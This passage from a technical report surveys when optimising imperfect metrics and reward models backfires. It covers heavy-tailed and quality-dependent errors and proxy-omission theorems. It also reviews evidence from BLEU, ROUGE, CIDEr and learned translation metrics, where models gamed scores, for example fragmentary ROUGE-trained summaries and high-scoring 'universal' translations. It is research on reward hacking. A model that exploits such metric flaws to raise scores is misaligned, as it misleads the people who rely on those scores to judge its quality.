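Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence can also help, because Rényi divergence gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen sharply. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this change. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the tuned model's outputs. In the example above, that ratio is 10 million for the extreme outputs, and the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.00015 for KL. The paper proves that limiting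 Rényi divergence also limits how far the reward can rise. The proof covers tails heavier than exponential but lighter than the $1/x^2$ tail used here. In experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the new penalty kept the training reward closer to a second, automatic "gold" reward than KL did, but people did not judge the outputs.

### Errors that depend on quality

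*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that results got worse at high levels of optimisation. If reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation should keep helping. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors are not independent of quality.

The gains from optimising a metric can vanish even when its error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. In one example, quality has a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly right. Only about one output in a billion has quality above 6, but roughly one in a thousand is a mediocre output that scores above 6 by luck. As the score threshold for selecting outputs rises, nearly all the selected outputs are mediocre, and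 their average quality returns to zero.

If the most variable scores belong to bad outputs, optimisation makes results worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose that a reward model's scores for right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that scores for wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n selection first raises accuracy and then lowers it towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

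$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for right answers is 1, the turnover comes after about 7 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and after about 3,000 when it is 1.25. The formula doesn't account for how common right answers are, and accuracy may not peak at exactly $n^\star$. Still, it shows why a developer who tested best-of-16 can't assume that best-of-1,000 will be better. Yano and colleagues found that both synthetic data and the scores of real reward models were consistent with the theory.

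*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models to imitate a "true" reward, itself an automatic score standing in for human judgment, and measured how the true reward changed as best-of-n drew more samples. In some cases it peaked and then fell. In others it fell from the start, or stayed flat or declined for a while and then suddenly rose. Declines were more pronounced when the reward models had less training data or noisier labels.

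Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an extreme case in which large errors tend to occur on low-quality outputs. As the score rises, expected quality falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have thinner tails, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. The harm from optimisation therefore depends on which outputs have the large errors as well as on how thick the tails are.

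### Improving one attribute at the expense of another

A metric can lead to worse outputs even when it has no random error, because it measures only part of quality. Suppose an image generator has a fixed budget to divide between detail $d$ and saturation $s$ (how vivid the colours are), with $d + s = 1$. People value both, with diminishing returns, but the metric measures only saturation:

$$\text{quality} = \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{s}, \qquad \text{metric} = s$$

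At $s = 0.2$, quality is 1.34. Raising the metric helps at first, because the images have plenty of detail and little colour, and quality peaks at 1.41 when $s = 0.5$. After that, the extra saturation improves quality by less than the loss of detail reduces it. Quality falls back to 1.34 at $s = 0.8$ and to 1 at $s = 1$, although the metric has risen the whole time.

This metric could look excellent in a validation study. Four images with saturation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give a correlation of 0.97 between metric and quality, but the image with the highest possible score is worse than all four.

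*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general problem. People care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because lowering it does not reduce the proxy and frees resources for attributes the proxy includes.

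That is not always bad, since the missing attributes may hardly matter. The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives overall utility below any chosen level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. This can happen when returns diminish or each further improvement requires more resources than the last. In the detail-and-saturation example, detail can't go below zero and quality stops falling at 1, but if quality were $\log d + \log s$, it would fall without limit.

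One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designer chooses.

Not every generator faces such a strict trade-off. If a summariser is limited to 48 tokens, those it uses to match a metric can crowd out other content. But a poorly trained summariser may waste many of its tokens, and training could then improve coverage and coherence together until little waste is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that gains in the proxy are real gains if the machine leaves the missing attributes unchanged and the proxy measures the value of the other attributes correctly. Another remedy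 is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever people currently value most. In the image example, that would mean switching from saturation to detail at about $s = 0.5$.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable optimiser does worse than the status quo unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A suitably limited optimiser can do better than the status quo even with a less detailed proxy. The paper calls this pattern "Goldilocks' law". It is a reason to optimise an imperfect metric moderately, although the theorem doesn't specify where to stop in a particular project.

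### Is any imperfect metric completely safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a higher score can never mean lower quality. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average metric score of a model $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true quality. The metric is *hackable* if there are two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

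A metric is unhackable if no model can have a higher average score than another but lower average quality. A metric can rank every individual output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a generator can write three summaries of a post, with quality 10, 6 and 0, and a metric scores them 10, 5 and 0. One model always writes the middle summary. Another writes the best one 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time. The second model has a higher average score, 5.5 against 5, but lower average quality, 5.5 against 6.

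The main theorem generalises this to any set of models that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that the probabilities of different choices can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable metric must either give every model the same score or rank all the models exactly as true quality does. In the example with three summaries, the second case requires the metric to equal quality, apart from a change of scale or zero point. The theorem still applies if we consider only models with nearly the best possible score, or only models that almost always make the same choice.

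The result is different when a developer picks from a finite list of models, such as five finished versions. Skalse and colleagues proved that imperfect but unhackable metrics always exist in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the theorem's conditions, which now require that the models' patterns of behaviour don't all lie on a single line. This excludes lists of two models, which always lie on a line. If the two differ in quality, a metric that gives them different scores ranks them either correctly or backwards.

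Even when a safe metric exists, a developer may not have found it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. But a reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

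The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A metric is hackable if it ranks a single pair of models in the wrong order, even if the difference in quality is tiny or training would never produce either model. Nearly every metric in this report is hackable by that standard, including those that have improved real systems. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers care about. The proxy must correlate with true reward under some starting model, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than that model had. This covers the image generator that gives up all its detail, but not cases where independent errors only shrink the gains.

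The path that training takes also matters. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some scoring errors can help policy-gradient training, while others do harm without causing reward hacking. Training can stall near a bad output that scores above the model's current average, even when the best output still scores highest, and true quality then improves more slowly.

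## What happened when text generators were trained on BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr?

BLEU, ROUGE and the caption metric CIDEr all reward overlap with reference texts, so a wrong text that copies the reference's wording can outscore a correct one that doesn't. From 2015, researchers trained translation, summarisation and image captioning models on these metrics, and some also asked people to rate the results.

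### What the three metrics count

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set and multiply the result by 100.

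Suppose the reference translation is "The committee did not approve the new budget on Friday". One system drops the "not", and another gives a correct paraphrase:

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Length factor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee did approve the new budget on Friday | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| The committee rejected the new budget on Friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

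The translation with the opposite meaning scores much higher than the correct paraphrase. If a model produced both during policy-gradient training and the baseline was 0.55, the update would make the wrong translation more probable and the correct one less probable. With a second reference containing "rejected", the paraphrase would score higher than the wrong translation, but the wrong translation would still score at least 0.67. So the paraphrase scores low because there is only one reference, while the mistranslation scores high because BLEU doesn't detect that the meaning is reversed.

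ROUGE divides by the reference's n-grams instead of the output's:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report the harmonic mean of its recall and precision. By that measure, the mistranslation above scores 0.95 and the paraphrase 0.78.

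*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric for image captions that compares each caption with several references and gives more weight to informative phrases. For each n-gram length, it turns a caption $c$ into a list of numbers $g^n(c)$, one per n-gram. Each number is higher if the n-gram is frequent in that caption and lower if it is common across the whole dataset, so "fire truck" counts for more than "on a". The score is the average cosine similarity to the $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

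$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The final CIDEr score is a weighted sum over n-gram lengths. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which set up the standard evaluation server for captions, adopted a variant called CIDEr-D. Because the metric's designers expected people to game it, CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeated phrases and penalises differences in length. It also includes a scaling factor, so scores can exceed 100.

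### Google's translator gained BLEU but not higher ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a large test of metric training. Google's researchers trained a translator on likelihood until it stopped improving, then continued with a mixture of likelihood and a reward for the model's own translations. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller. It also scores the worse of the two committee sentences higher, at 0.71 against 0.50.

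For English to French, with 36 million training sentence pairs, the average BLEU score of eight runs rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data, but the gain didn't carry over to the test set, where BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

The researchers then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 examples from 0 to 6, with the competing translations side by side. Metric training had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82.

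Google's researchers suggest three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what raters value. In their figures, an older phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so moving from it to the likelihood-trained system raised the rating by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. As a rough estimate, metric training should then have added about 0.14 points, which a study of 500 examples could miss. The result therefore shows only that any benefit was too small to detect, not that metric training harmed the translations.

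Adjusting the search for the best translation also produced some of the BLEU gain without metric training. With no adjustment, metric training raised BLEU on the French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. With a correction for length and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated, the likelihood-trained model scored 31.4 and the metric-trained one 32.2, so the difference fell from 1.7 points to 0.8. Google left metric training out of its experiments on production data because it was unclear whether it improved real quality. A later review, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), reports that it was hard to improve on stronger baselines with reinforcement learning.

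### Summaries with the highest ROUGE were the hardest to read

Human ratings were much clearer in summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, first to maximise likelihood and then to maximise ROUGE-L, either alone or mixed with likelihood. They used a method that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) had developed for captions in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. This method uses the score of the model's greedy output as a baseline, so training raises the probability of a sampled text only if it scores higher than what the model would normally produce.

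For each of 100 test articles, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts. The workers saw the article and the reference summary but didn't know where each summary came from.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
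| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture of both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE scores and the worst ratings. The most common fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences near the end. In one example about the racing driver Jenson Button, the ROUGE-trained summary ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained summary, written mostly in complete sentences, scored 41.58. Fragments can match words in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether they form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

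Training raised the target metric a good deal, so the failure came from what the metric doesn't measure rather than from a weak training signal. The mixed objective did better because likelihood penalises improbable word sequences, including most broken sentences. It beat likelihood alone by only about 0.3 points on each scale, though, and its fluent summaries weren't always accurate. In the Button example, the mixed model's summary wrongly calls Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

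The references were also part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article in this dataset to its reference summary. Of the 20 references they examined that had done badly in this comparison, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A summariser trained to match them can therefore get a lower ROUGE score for leaving out facts that aren't in the article.

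### Captions improved when the metric covered more

Image captioning had more references, with at least five per image in the COCO dataset. Training on CIDEr-D raised the score of Rennie and colleagues' captioner from 94.0 to 106.3. Its scores also rose on BLEU-4 (BLEU with n-grams of up to four words), ROUGE-L and METEOR, another overlap metric from translation. These metrics all compare captions with the same references, so they are a weak check on one another, and none of these figures is a human rating.

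Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge captions in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. They were wary of the usual metrics because the best systems in a 2015 competition had outscored human captions on them, although people were still much better at the task. They first tried SPICE, which converts captions into objects, attributes and relationships and compares those instead of the wording. In earlier work, SPICE was the only metric that correlated strongly with human ratings.

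Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire engine, the caption described a bus "on a city street on a street with a bus on the street" and kept repeating itself until it was cut off. The repetition lowered the score only slightly because SPICE is relatively insensitive to grammar. Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements for a metric: captions that people like should score highly, and people should like the captions that score highly. SPICE met the first but not the second, a failure that a correlation study on existing captions can easily miss.

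The researchers therefore added SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights and named the sum SPIDEr. They compared a captioner trained on SPIDEr with one trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and with the likelihood-trained model that both started from. Three experienced crowdworkers rated each caption for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority rating counted. The likelihood-trained model's captions were "not bad" for 38% of images. Both metric-trained models did significantly better. The SPIDEr-trained model's share was 4 percentage points higher than that of the model trained on the four-metric mix, even though the SPIDEr-trained model scored lower on all the standard metrics. Human-written captions reached 87% in a separate check.

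In this case, people preferred the captions from metric training. The definitions given to raters mostly concerned whether a caption correctly described the main objects and events. SPICE measures this fairly directly, while CIDEr kept the wording close to normal captions. The comparison doesn't show how people would have rated captions from training on CIDEr alone, because the human evaluation didn't include any.

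A better training signal also helped. Ranzato and colleagues' method gives every word the score of the whole caption. Liu and colleagues completed each partial caption several times and averaged the scores to estimate how good the latest word was. When they reimplemented the older method with the four-metric mix as its reward, they needed ten runs with different settings to get close to their own result. Some early failures of metric training may therefore have come from poor optimisation as well as poor metrics.

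### Does the reward make any difference?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether a model trained on a metric learns from it at all. They trained a German-to-English translation model with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

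Their explanation is that training made the model more confident in words it already favoured, which they call the *peakiness effect*. Even a constant reward could do this. Suppose a word has a probability of 90%. Nine updates in ten draw that word and raise its probability a little, while one in ten draws something else and lowers it by about nine times as much. These changes cancel out on average, but the same context rarely appears more than a handful of times in training, so often only the small rises happen. A more confident model produces fewer odd words, which can raise BLEU even when the reward provides no information.

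The same mechanism makes it hard to promote a better word that the model gives a low probability, because training almost never samples it. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the correct token became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In the real translation model, when the reference word wasn't the model's most probable word, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Choshen and colleagues assume that only one word is correct in each position, so they don't count a synonym as a success, but a BLEU reward with a single reference has much the same limitation.

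Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the original experiment had left the model little to learn. They trained translators in two situations. In the first, the model had already learned from the same dataset that supplied the rewards, and BLEU rose from 34.12 to at most 34.68. In the second, the model came from a different domain and had to adapt:

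| Training after the change of domain | BLEU | Rise in average probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 27.08 | 104% |
| Likelihood on the new references | 29.38 | 25% |

The constant reward increased peakiness the most and brought no gain, so peakiness can't explain the improvement from BLEU rewards. Subtracting the running average helped because BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, training raises the probability of even a bad translation when it samples one. Minimum risk training compares five sampled translations of the same sentence, which gives an even clearer signal.

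Both papers can be right about the cases they tested. Metric training has little effect when a model has already learned most of what it can from the data, and small BLEU gains may then not come from the reward. When there is more to learn and the signal is good enough, the reward does change the model. But neither paper collected human ratings, so Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply shows that a model can learn from a BLEU reward, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the result. Likelihood training also produced higher BLEU scores than every BLEU-trained version when references for the new domain were available.

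### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

Best-of-n selection involves no training, so a weak training signal can't explain a failure. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE with three reward models fitted to their labellers' choices. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post with a likelihood-trained summariser of 1.3 billion parameters, took the one each metric scored highest, and had labellers judge the quality of the selected summaries.

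Selecting summaries by ROUGE improved them less than selecting them by any of the reward models. The improvement also peaked at fewer samples and then declined much faster. Even at 2,048 samples, best-of-n moves the output distribution by only about 6.6 nats of KL divergence, so ROUGE failed under fairly mild optimisation. The problem must be the metric or its references. For example, ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order, and each post had only one reference, which labellers often considered worse than the best models' summaries.

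ROUGE also became less informative as the summariser improved. When labellers compared two summaries from a likelihood-trained model, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Those summaries were harder to tell apart, and labellers agreed with one another less often, but the largest reward model still matched their choices 62% of the time.

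When the researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise much more strongly against an earlier reward model, labellers' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, until the summaries the model rated higher tended to be worse. Gehrmann also points out that the study compared its reward models with ROUGE but not with existing metrics of semantic similarity. The study therefore shows that ROUGE was a poor target for selection, but not that a reward model was the best replacement.

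## Do metrics learned from human ratings solve the problem?

BLEU gives a correct paraphrase a low score because it only counts matching words. A metric trained on people's ratings can give the paraphrase a high score, and the scores from such metrics have usually been closer to people's judgments than BLEU's. Optimising these metrics has improved some translations, but it has also raised the scores of translations that people found no better, or worse. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers regularly hire professionals to judge outputs that metrics have also scored.

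### How people mark a translation

Under the *MQM* protocol (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, minor or major. A formula, rather than the translator, then produces the overall score by adding up penalties, typically 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a lower total is better. Most translators would presumably count the missing "not" in the committee sentence as major.

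*ESA* (Error Span Annotation) requires less of annotators, who mark errors as minor or major without naming a category, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this score to be more robust than a plain rating because the annotators have just looked for errors. The scores are still noisy. When annotators for the same language pair all rated one shared batch of texts, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. For English to Chinese, with 39 annotators, it was 0.23.

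### How a metric learns from ratings

The best-known learned metrics for translation are BLEURT, COMET and MetricX. Each starts as a language model that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Developers then adjust it to predict human scores. With a source sentence $x$, a translation $y$, a reference $r$ and a human score $h$, training minimises something like

$$\sum_i \big(f_\phi(x_i, y_i, r_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

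where $f_\phi$ is the metric and $\phi$ its parameters.

BLEURT takes only the translation and the reference as input. Because human ratings were scarce, its developers at Google first trained it on millions of artificially altered sentences to predict, among other things, the scores of older metrics such as BLEU. They then trained it on human ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). COMET converts the source, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers and predicts the rating from their similarities and differences. Google trained MetricX first on 0-to-100 ratings and then on MQM penalties, so lower scores are better, as in MQM.

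*Quality estimation* metrics, such as CometKiwi, are trained on the same kind of ratings but take only $x$ and $y$ as input, without a reference. This works because the underlying multilingual language model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. These metrics are convenient for optimisation because a developer can score any translation of any text, including text that nobody has translated before.

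### Training a translator on BLEURT

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT and, for comparison, on a smoothed version of BLEU. Training on BLEU brought limited gains, while training on BLEURT raised the metric scores substantially. In a human evaluation, the BLEURT-trained models also improved on adequacy and coverage, conveying more of the source's meaning and leaving less of it out. This is a better result than Google got from its BLEU-like reward, which hardly changed people's ratings.

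Yan and others (2023) tested a range of metrics as rewards in minimum risk training and found that BLEURT gives high scores to certain "universal" translations whatever the source sentence. A translation model can therefore get a high reward by producing the same text every time. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, cite this as a case of absurd translations with high scores. Yan and others traced the fault partly to biases in BLEURT's training data and partly to the way such metrics work, and they made the reward more robust by adding constraints on individual tokens.

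The two results are compatible. People rate the output of real translation systems, which is nearly always related to the source, so the ratings contain little evidence about how badly an unrelated sentence should score. Training on BLEURT can therefore improve a translation model whose output stays close to ordinary translations. If training moves the output further away, the score is no longer a good measure of quality, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

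### Choosing a translation by minimum Bayes risk

Many developers use learned metrics without any training, by selecting among samples. With a quality estimation metric this is ordinary best-of-n selection, which translation researchers call QE decoding. A metric that needs a reference seems useless here, since there is none for a new text. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding gets round this by using the model's own samples as stand-in references. It picks

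$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y')$$

where $C$ is the set of sampled translations and $u(y, y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y'$ serves as the reference.

Suppose a model produces three translations of a sentence that means "The committee did not approve the new budget on Friday". The scores below are invented. The averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to all three.

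| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The committee did not approve the new budget on Friday | – | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B: The committee rejected the new budget on Friday | 0.90 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C: The committee approved the new budget on Friday | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 |

MBR picks A, the candidate that agrees best with the others, and rejects the outlier, C. The method is appealing because a mistake that occurs in only one sample lowers that sample's agreement with the others.

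MBR can pick a wrong translation when most samples contain the same mistake. For example, B could instead be a second wrong translation, "The committee has approved the new budget on Friday". If the two wrong translations score 0.95 against each other and 0.60 against A, each averages about 0.78 and A averages 0.60, so MBR picks a wrong one. If the metric doesn't take the source as input, nothing in the calculation can correct this.

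### People did not prefer what a single metric chose

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran the most thorough human test of these methods in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, produce 128 translations of each text, and selected among them with many metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding. They computed automatic scores for 14 language pairs and collected professional-style MQM annotations for six of them: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Malayalam and Hindi, and Chinese into English, with 400 source segments per pair. A single rater marked all the competing translations of a given segment, so that differences in strictness between raters affected every method equally.

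Selection worked very well according to the automatic scores. MBR decoding with MetricX cut the average MetricX penalty from 1.58 to 0.66. This drop is weak evidence of better translations, because the decoding used MetricX to choose them. But the score on XCOMET-XXL, a large metric from the COMET family that was not used in the selection, also rose, from 82.3 to 85.5.

The human annotators saw no such gain. Decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English and a quality estimation version of MetricX for English to Malayalam. Across the study, that quality estimation version produced translations that people rated lower than the greedy ones but that six other learned metrics rated higher.

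The error categories suggest what went wrong. These are the average MQM penalties for user reviews translated from Chinese into English:

| Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| MBR with an ensemble | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

MetricX selected translations that were smoother but wrong more often. In one case, a customer asks whether a parcel has been shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. In the translation that MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected, the seller says that the item isn't in stock. The annotator gave this translation 10 points for accuracy errors. MetricX gave it a penalty of 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the greedy translation, which had no accuracy errors.

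The ensemble in the table ranks the 128 candidates separately by each of a dozen or so metrics, from BLEU to COMET and MetricX, and takes the candidate with the best average rank. It was the best method overall in the study, significantly better than greedy decoding, and had the lowest penalty in five of the six language pairs. In the two pairs with results by type of text, it made fewer errors than greedy decoding in five of seven domains and more in the other two, both news. Kovacs and colleagues think ensembles help because different metrics have different biases. The out-of-stock translation, for example, lost because CometKiwi and COMET both scored it below the greedy one.

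The single-metric result contradicts several earlier studies. Kovacs and colleagues cite work by Freitag and others (2022 and 2023) and by Tomani and others (2023) in which human raters preferred MBR or QE decoding to greedy decoding. They attribute the difference to improvements in translation systems. Older systems often produced awkward sentences, so selecting for fluency helped enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and annotators rated them above the professional reference translations in all six pairs. This left little fluency to gain, so the metric's errors outweighed the improvement.

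This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Nobody reran an older system with the same annotators, and the earlier studies also differed in languages and metrics. Only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one model. The comparison does show that a metric's past agreement with human judgment doesn't guarantee future agreement, even when the metric hasn't changed.

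Kovacs and colleagues also computed Kendall's tau on these outputs, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. For the learned metrics, tau was between about 0.03 and 0.34, depending on the language pair. These values are hard to interpret because correlations fall among outputs that a metric has already selected, even when the selection helped, so the direct comparison with greedy decoding is much stronger evidence.

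### Why switching to a related metric doesn't remove the bias

A common precaution is to optimise one metric and evaluate with another. If both metrics make the same mistakes, however, selection for the first also selects for the second one's errors. Extend the model from earlier in which a metric is quality plus error, and split the error into a shared part $B$ and a private part $E$:

$$M_1 = Q + B + E_1, \qquad M_2 = Q + B + E_2$$

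Suppose all four variables are independent standard normal draws. If a program selects a translation that scores 3 on $M_1$, the translation's expected quality is 1, because quality accounts for a third of the variance in $M_1$. Its expected score on $M_2$ is 2. The held-out metric therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of two, compared with three for the optimised metric. Without the shared part, the average rise in $M_2$ would equal the average rise in quality.

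Learned translation metrics often start from similar language models and train on the same WMT ratings. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. They also drew 20 translations of each text from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and applied MBR decoding with different metrics. For English to Chinese, decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. MetricX and CometKiwi scores also improved, but chrF, an overlap metric based on characters instead of words, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

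A fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase can also lower it. So Pombal and colleagues compared the effect of COMET-based selection with that of switching from the 7-billion-parameter model to its 70-billion-parameter version, without selecting by a metric. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. With COMET-based selection, they did so for about 63%, and for about a third of the texts COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations with unchanged chrF scored nearly 2 COMET points higher on average. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

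Decoding with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in a similar way, but less, even though COMET played no part in the selection. The researchers then replaced chrF with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 conference, and found that COMET similarly overstated the quality of a system that had used COMET for MBR. Selecting translations with a language model prompted to grade them also raised that model's own grades and lowered the scores from metrics built for translation.

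Using a metric to filter training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random improved the model's scores on every metric, including BLEU and chrF, but people did not judge the translations. Filtering gives the metric less direct influence because the model still learns from whole human or web translations and nothing selects its outputs afterwards.

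The proposed correction doesn't need new ratings. A regression, fitted only on systems that never optimised the compromised metric, predicts that metric from a set of others. It then estimates the score the system in question would have received without optimising the metric. On WMT24 data with human judgments, the corrected scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The method helps only to the extent that the other metrics are sound.

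### First by metrics, lower with people: WMT25

WMT's 2025 machine translation task provided a large test outside the laboratory. Teams submitted translation systems for up to 31 language pairs, and the organisers first ranked them with a score called AutoRank. For most pairs, AutoRank combined five metrics: MetricX, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi and two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to grade translations. The best system for each pair gets 1.0, and higher scores are worse. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some participants had optimised their systems for these metrics and that human results would replace the ranking.

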